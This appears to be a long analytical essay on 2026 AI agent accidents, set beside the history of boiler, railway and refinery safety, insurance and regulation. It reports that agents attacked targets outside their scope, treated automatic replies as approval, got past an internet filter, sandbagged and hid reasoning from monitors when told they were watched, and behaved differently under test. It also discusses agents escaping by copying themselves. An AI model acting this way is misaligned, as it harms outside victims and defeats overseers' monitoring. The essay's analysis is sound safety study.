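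Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt such an attack and fail to finish it. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's attacks on outside targets. In results that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. This drop required no retraining, so an engineering remedy can suppress a trained habit even if it doesn't remove it. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval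 even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Refusing such requests by default might prevent some of these attacks.

It is hard to know how Astra would behave outside a test, because it often suspected that it was in one. This could distort the results in either direction: a model might leave a decoy alone because it suspects a trap, or attack a software project because it believes the project is fake. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but thought it could learn little about the model from this, partly because Astra mentioned being tested so often.

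Astra behaved much better than Sol in a situation modelled on one accident but worse in one modelled on another, so the evidence doesn't support a single verdict on Astra. A remedy that works in the first situation may not help in the second.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Investigators need to find out why an agent did something as well as what it did. METR worked out the motive for the Hugging Face attack largely from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found such reasoning less useful with Astra, which was less likely than earlier models to mention its misbehaviour in it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less and occasionally escaped detection. When OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hid secret reasoning inside innocent-looking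 text.

Astra could also do more without writing down its reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which the model repeatedly passes its internal results through the same layers. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, and is still looking for the cause.

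Steamboat engineers could see the water level in their boilers more clearly once glass gauges spread. AI developers may be losing a similar way to check their systems. OpenAI says that if later models decline in the same way, it will probably soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

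### How long does a model stay the same?

Boilers and brakes changed slowly enough that people could keep using what they had learned. The French rule for the thickness of boiler plates lasted 37 years. In 1877 the Board of Trade asked for automatic train brakes, and 12 years later Parliament could still require the same thing.

AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that leading models stay at the top for a median of about seven weeks. A model can remain in service after a competitor overtakes it, but a single company's models also follow one another quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* puts the release of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the Zero Energy results, so the two releases were roughly 11 weeks apart. The public learned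 of the Medicare breach 14 weeks after it happened, longer than the gap between those releases.

Fast replacement can also improve safety. It probably helped to make western steamboats safer, and a new AI model likewise gives its developer a chance to include a remedy. The remedy must then carry over to later models, which developers can check by repeating old tests. OpenAI, for example, tests new models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety rules) that worked on earlier ones. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked generally rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. This shows that protection can improve from one generation to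 the next, although the result concerns misuse rather than accidents, and the testers still found a way round every system's safeguards.

Old tests can't reveal a new kind of failure, and new tests go out of date quickly. AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the Astra models beat it as soon as AISI tried them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol failed every time. A successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measured how well the models could hack, not whether they stayed within their instructions. The results suggest that an attack on an outsider by GPT-6.2 Astra could do more damage, but they can't show whether such an attack is more or less likely.

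### Updating every copy at once

Optimists can reply that software makes the later steps of the learning cycle much quicker. The pump that kept steamboat boilers full at the dock took decades to spread, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it for every customer in a day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company added monitoring for misbehaviour to all customers' use of Astra with tools, even though this takes significant computing power.

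This is a real advantage, and it gives developers more time to find the cause. But the monitors depend partly on the written reasoning that Astra has made less informative. A central update also doesn't fix the permissions and backups on a customer's own machines, where accidents like Lemkin's begin. And once people have downloaded a model to run themselves, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make them install it.

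## Who pays for agent accidents, and who can require a remedy?

When an agent causes an accident, the business using it or the outsider it harms usually pays first. Insurers could give businesses and developers a reason to prevent accidents, as British boiler insurers did for mill owners, but most insurance that covers AI doesn't yet involve inspecting it. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their riskiest work after the incidents of 2026, though each decided for itself when to resume. European officials can now make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. American states rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly audits.

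### Who bears the loss?

A business's insurance may cover only part of the loss when its agent makes a costly mistake. Companies that use other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk, according to a report that the broker Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in the finding.

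*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, considers who would be insured after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably pay for restoring data and for lost business, because such policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. The agent's operator is in a weaker position, because its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers claims that it did its work badly, generally applies only if someone alleges a wrongful act. The victim would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack, not just that the agent went rogue.

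So the insurer most likely to pay is the victim's, and it has no access to the agent. Boiler insurers, by contrast, covered the boiler's owner and could inspect the boiler.

Developers bear some losses too. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without limit) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully cover. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in the National Law Review, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

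A developer that pays for its own accidents has good reason to prevent them. Anthropic has a lot to lose, since it is expected to be worth over $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a company can't lose more than it has, so an accident that does twice that much damage costs its owners no more than one that just bankrupts it. This incentive is therefore weakest for the worst accidents.

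### Do insurers inspect agents as they inspected boilers?

British boiler insurers mostly sold inspection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurance could also encourage safety in AI. Companies would adopt safety practices to get lower premiums, the practices would become standard and cheaper, and more companies would then be willing to use AI.

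Most AI insurance doesn't work like this yet. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This means that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer that has not mentioned AI in a policy is unlikely to have inspected the customer's agents.

Some insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" from a general liability policy. Verisk's definition of generative AI, printed in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including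 code. Most current agents would fit this definition, though Verisk is also considering a separate exclusion for them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far.

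It's unclear whether exclusions would make agents safer. A business that bears its own losses should be more careful, but it also loses an insurer that might have sent an inspector. The broker Marsh, which represents buyers and so has reason to oppose exclusions, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere. A Verisk executive in effect replied in *Insurance Journal* that insurers who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

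Specialist policies cover AI explicitly. Munich Re offers one for errors by AI models, with a limit of up to $50 million, a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to insure small and medium-sized American businesses against agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. But some policies cover only a model named in advance, so they may not cover its replacement, and developers replace models every few months. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could rule out almost any agent built on a large AI model.

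The closest thing to boiler inspection is AIUC-1, a standard that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, as a car with airbags does. LRQA, a firm that works with AIUC, says certification enabled ElevenLabs to get an insurance policy for its voice agents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm Schellman independently collects evidence. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, using thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.

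These descriptions come from companies that sell the service, and they give no accident rates for certified and uncertified agents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes a broader case for insurance. Trout now works at AIUC but did the research before he joined. AIUC also has a potential conflict of interest, because it needs customers and decides which of them pass. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar problem, because their income came from the owners' fees. An insurer that pays the claims has a reason to be strict, but the strength of that reason depends on how much of its own money is at risk.

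Even a strict inspector of this kind sees less of an agent than the British insurance engineers saw of a boiler, which they examined from the inside. The tests cover an agent's behaviour and the auditors look at a company's controls, but AIUC-1 doesn't seem to involve examining how a developer trained the underlying model.

### Are there enough data to set a premium?

Before adding its costs and profit, an insurer has to charge

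premium = chance of a loss × average size of the loss.

In the 1860s about 2 in 10,000 insured British boilers exploded each year. At that rate, the 3 shillings (£0.15) a year that the first insurer charged for cover alone would pay for an average claim of

£0.15 / 0.0002 = £750.

Insurers don't know either number for agents. Econofact reports that they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear the losses could be enormous. Americans had filed more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI by the end of 2025, but most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from it about how often agents break things.

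Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for a year and none makes a claim. By a standard rule of thumb, the yearly chance of a loss could still be as high as 3 / 1,000, or 0.3 percent. If a loss costs $1 million, the right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3,000. Now suppose that the businesses switch to a new model every seven weeks. The insurer then has only about 135 business-years of experience with each model, and the upper limit rises to

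3 / 135 × $1 million ≈ $22,000.

Experience with the old model is still useful, but the insurer can't know how much of it applies to the new one.

Common-cause failure is a harder problem. One boiler's explosion did not make boilers in other towns explode, so an insurer with thousands of them could expect a fairly steady number of claims. Take an insurer that covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average it pays

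10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million.

If the accidents are independent, the insurer should pay more than twice its average annual payout only about once in 600 years. If all the businesses use the same model and one defect harms them all at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the worst.

Insurers can partly make up for missing accident data by testing the models in simulations, which *Hindustan Times* describes as a de facto audit. This testing could be useful even when the policy covers only a small part of the possible loss. But a model that detects a test may behave differently when a customer uses it.

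### What developers stopped doing

OpenAI and Anthropic reacted to the summer's break-ins faster than insurers or legislators. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

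OpenAI soon paused work again. On 20 September one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

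OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the best evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a planned product over a fault it found before release. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the fault by then, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether the new model was safe enough to release.

In February 2026, before any of this happened, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer. Anthropic's concern is understandable, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But a developer that has just had an accident may also have no lead. The pauses of 2026 each delayed developers by only a few weeks, so they are weak evidence that developers would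 accept a long one.

### Who can order a remedy?

After the Armagh rail accident, the Board of Trade could order a railway to adopt block signalling, interlocking and automatic brakes by a fixed date. In some ways the European Commission has had broader powers over AI developers since August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Board's power was narrower, but it was easier to use because Parliament had named three remedies that already worked.

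| Measure | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models, require changes, order a withdrawal and impose fines | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report some incidents; the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
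| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must have independent audits every year | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal monitoring, outside audits and a board committee on safety | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

An Illinois law adds regular inspection. Auditors, who must be independent third parties, will examine the safety practices of developers of the most advanced models (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*). Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Legislators modelled it on the laws of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

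An audit alone doesn't require a developer to fix the problems found. Before 1889, Britain's railway inspectors couldn't require companies to install the signalling they recommended, but most companies did so anyway. Audits may therefore help, particularly if the public can read the findings, but they will probably help least with the most reluctant developers.

The White House accord also relies on outside audits, but the government can't enforce it. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might enforce it indirectly. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the responsible executives. That might make executives act on warnings, but also discourage staff from writing them down.

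Congress may change the states' powers. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

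Technology companies want one national rule because complying with many is expensive. But American boiler makers got their national code partly because Massachusetts had acted first, and stricter state laws could help bring about a national rule for AI in the same way. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what they will do about AI.

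### Would early rules fix the wrong design?

In the law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey uses the steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 to criticise SB 1047, an AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Lindsey reads the Acts as a slow move from vague rules to detailed ones and then to central enforcement. Lindsey concludes that AI regulation needs technical expertise, central oversight and rules that officials can update, and that it should cover how people use AI as well as how developers build it.

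The explosion figures support the advice on boiler tests and licences better than the advice on central oversight. Explosions fell below their earlier trend after the detailed Act of 1852 but not after the vague one of 1838. If the 1852 Act caused that drop, tests and licences worked well almost twenty years before Congress centralised the service. The *Sultana* disaster is better evidence for central oversight, because the rules that should have stopped the boat already existed.

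Detailed rules can also end up applying to machines they weren't written for, as Lindsey acknowledges. In 1865 Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Members were thinking of steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons. By the 1890s the same law applied to cars of about one ton, and Parliament did not repeal the flag rule until 1896. Some historians blame the law for Britain's slow start in car making.

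SB 1047 had a similar weakness. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost over $100 million. Analysts whom Lindsey cites expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would not have covered later models trained with the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold, and a more efficient model could be dangerous without reaching it.

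Parliament largely avoided this problem in 1889 by specifying what a brake had to do and letting companies choose the device. Legislators could do the same for agents by requiring, for example, that an agent in a hacking test have no route to outside computers, and that a business be able to restore anything its agent deletes. Engineers already know most of the methods, and the requirements would still make sense for the next model. Such a rule is harder to write for a habit learned in training, because an inspector can't check for a habit as directly as for an open internet connection.

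## Would small agent accidents warn of a catastrophic one?

Some small agent accidents would warn of a catastrophic one. A small accident gives useful warning if its cause could also produce a catastrophe and people act on it in time. An agent that gets round a restriction when little is at stake may well do the same when the stakes are high. But a fall in the number of small accidents doesn't prove that a large one has become less likely. A fault shared by every copy of a model could cause a disaster with hardly any small accidents before it.

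### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a book on preventing industrial accidents. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought accidents at all three levels mostly had the same causes, so a factory could prevent major injuries by preventing the far more common minor ones.

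Nobody can check his figures, because his original files do not exist, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. His description of them also changed, as the safety consultant Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person, though Heinrich mentioned no new research. The fourth edition said he had studied over 5,000 cases. At his own ratio, about

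5,000 × 300 / 330 ≈ 4,500

of those cases would have hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept records of such events.

The ratio also can't apply to every kind of accident. A builder who steps backwards through a hole on the tenth floor does not have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt. And many people misunderstand the top of the triangle, which does not represent deaths, let alone explosions. Heinrich counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation official, which covered almost anything that needed more than first aid.

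American insurance claims suggest that serious injuries don't fall as much as small ones. Manuele compares workers' claims in 1999 and 2003. Claims between $10,000 and $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. This is good evidence against a fixed ratio between small and serious injuries, but serious claims did fall, so there could still be a weaker link.

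*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a larger study, used 13 years of data from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. The link was weaker for the less severe incidents. The study did not test whether the minor incidents and the deaths had the same causes. A badly run workplace could have more of both for unrelated reasons, in which case preventing the minor incidents would not prevent the deaths.

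### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, they did not notice the tower was overfilling because the control system showed the wrong level. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was 158 feet deep. The tower overflowed through its relief valves into a drum with an open stack, and liquid shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people in and around nearby temporary trailers and injured another 180.

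BP's managers had been judging safety mainly by how often workers got hurt. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. But leaks and spills had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Senior managers considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

For example, suppose a refinery has 95 falls and cuts and 5 leaks a year, and only a leak can lead to an explosion. The managers hand out better boots and gloves but neglect the pipes. Falls and cuts drop to 40 a year, while leaks rise to 8. The total drops from 100 to 48, so the refinery appears about twice as safe. But if each leak is as dangerous as before, the risk of an explosion has risen by 60 percent.

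Texas City did have precursors. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and the refinery's owners investigated at most two of them as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years, the liquid rose above the range its gauge could measure. The CSB found that workers did not report these high levels and that managers did not check the computer records for them.

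A small accident is therefore a precursor if slightly more of the same thing, or slightly worse luck, would have made it a disaster. This is true of an overfilled tower but usually not of a twisted ankle. Manuele makes a similar exception to his criticism of Heinrich, because he thinks frequent accidents may predict serious ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as electricity or heavy vehicles. But people still have to recognise a precursor, which NASA failed to do with the Shuttle's O-rings.

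### Agents that overstep when little is at stake

An agent's honest mistake, such as booking the wrong flight, is like a twisted ankle. Getting round a restriction to finish a task is more like a leak. Counting both together could mislead a developer as badly as the injury rate misled BP. GPT-6 Astra caused fewer unwanted outcomes than its predecessor in simulated office work but completed more supply-chain attacks in one of AISI's tests.

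There is a good argument that overreach and deception will show up in small ways first. Training can give a model a general habit, such as treating restrictions as obstacles to get around. People give agents far more trivial tasks than critical ones, so the habit should usually cause trouble in a trivial task first. An agent that isn't very capable will also be bad at hiding what it has done.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's violations would cause a catastrophe, and that its developer needs to see 20 violations before it notices the habit and corrects it. The chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is

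1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2 percent.

If customers have given their agents so much power that one violation in ten would be catastrophic, the chance is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

The model and its developer would be the same in a small accident and a catastrophic one. So even if small accidents are precursors to a catastrophic one, they help protect people only while most agents do work that can't cause much harm.

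The break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument well, because OpenAI's agents had overstepped in smaller ways in the weeks before. But these incidents didn't lead OpenAI to stop the tests in time.

### Reasons a catastrophe might come without warning

A model's record can't show what it would do with abilities it doesn't have. GPT-5.5's record in AISI's test, for example, contained no sign of the supply-chain attacks that Astra later completed. A still more capable model might find a way to cause harm that no earlier model had tried, and its developer would have no earlier accidents of that kind to learn from.

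A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during tests. Developers could accidentally make this worse by training a model against the misbehaviour their monitors catch, which may remove clumsy deception but leave the skilful kind. Monitors would then record fewer violations, but the most dangerous ones would remain.

And some errors can't be undone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves anywhere else, as FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. OpenAI could therefore still turn them off. If an agent copied itself to computers its developer didn't control, the developer might learn exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to stop the agent.

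Small accidents can still be useful warnings, but they are much more informative about habits a model already shows openly than about new abilities or well-hidden habits.

### When every copy fails at once

Common-cause failures are a problem for learning as well as for insurance, because people can learn from small accidents only if failures come a few at a time. Take 1,000 machines, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. On average,

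1,000 × 0.001 = 1

machine fails each day. If the machines fail independently, their owners see a steady trickle of single failures. Now suppose that all the machines share one defect, and that each day there is a 0.001 chance of something triggering it in all of them at once. The average is still one failure a day, but either nothing fails or everything does.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect and trigger |
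|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails on a given day | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 100 or more fail on a given day | Less than 1 in 10^160 | 0.1% |
| Chance that nothing fails for a whole year | Practically zero | 69% |

Engineers will have about 365 accidents to study in the first year if the machines fail independently. If the machines share the defect, there will probably be no accidents that year, and the first one will involve all 1,000 machines.

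Boiler explosions on steamboats were nearly independent of one another. Many boats had the same flaw in how the feed pump was driven, but each crew let its own boilers run low on water at its own landing, so the boats blew up one at a time. Copies of an AI model also share defects, but a single event can more easily trigger them in many copies at once. That event could be a faulty update, or a misleading web page that thousands of agents read on the same morning.

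The Hugging Face attack was partly like this. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes hundreds of instances that shared their discoveries and divided the work. One agent's idea could spread to others. But many agents on the message board did not join the attack, so even copies in close contact don't always fail together.

Developers can make failures more independent by releasing an update in stages. If ten of 1,000 customers get it first, a defect that shows up right away affects only those ten. But this doesn't help with a defect that stays hidden until everyone has the update.

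### The debate about warning shots

Writers on AI risk call an accident a "warning shot" if it is frightening enough to make people act but not so bad that they can't. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots and AI would seem fine until it was suddenly too late. The post considers a catastrophe without warning less likely now, partly because AI systems are good at some things and bad at others, so a misaligned system might fail in public before it became unstoppable. It recommends planning for ambiguous warnings as well as clear ones.

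*We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* adds that politics can change fast once officials are afraid. It argues that governments should be ready to shut down dangerous AI development within weeks of such an event. There is a precedent for speed in the Armagh accident, after which Parliament passed a brake law within 79 days, following years of delay, but requiring brakes was a much smaller demand than shutting down AI development.

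Sceptics doubt that a warning would come in time or that people would understand it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning as convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. The warning would also have to come before the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will take a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it means.

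The most detailed case against relying on warning shots is *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that favours halting the development of more capable AI. It argues that an effective warning has to be sudden and surprising, and that people have to blame AI for it and respond by restraining AI. It adds that a workable policy should be ready. The post then applies these criteria to possible disasters.

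- **A pandemic that someone started with AI's help.** It would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Governments might even speed up AI development to find a treatment. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, and the post says governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.
- **An attack on critical infrastructure.** People might be used to smaller attacks by then, and many would want more AI for defence. How much people notice also depends on the disruption to daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated and made less of an impression.

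The criteria also fit the railway cases, in which Parliament acted after the sudden disaster at Armagh but put off acting on the steady toll among shunters. Legislators could likewise put off acting on agent accidents if these become common before one of them is shocking.

### Did the accidents of 2026 change anything?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Others disagreed about what the warning was. In WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares says people should take it as a warning not to make AI models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money, because investors take them as evidence that the models are powerful. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes how some people saw the attack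 as the start of a machine civilisation, while others saw an ordinary security failure with careless passwords and permissions. These interpretations lead to different remedies, so even a well-documented accident may not produce agreement on what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed some of their views. The Indian Express reports that they had expected companies to apply basic controls better than they did, and that they now see agents as better at exploiting weak controls than they had thought. Their optimism had depended partly on companies being careful. They still don't think humans are losing control of AI, since the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them and people could still intervene. They want companies to be liable for the harm their agents do, including during testing.

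OpenAI tightened its alignment requirements, isolated its test environments further, restricted internet access and spent more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. It later set up a system for disclosing incidents and published six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described the first set of changes as the least OpenAI could do. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

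Governments have mostly made proposals. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. In October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without being told to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that developers and countries should also report near misses in a common format so others can compare them.

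OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence on whether small events can be enough to make a company act. It continued its tests despite the warnings of May and June, but in September it stopped a training run after a single agent got past an internet filter. The company had evidently become quicker to act on a warning sign, but only after a serious accident.
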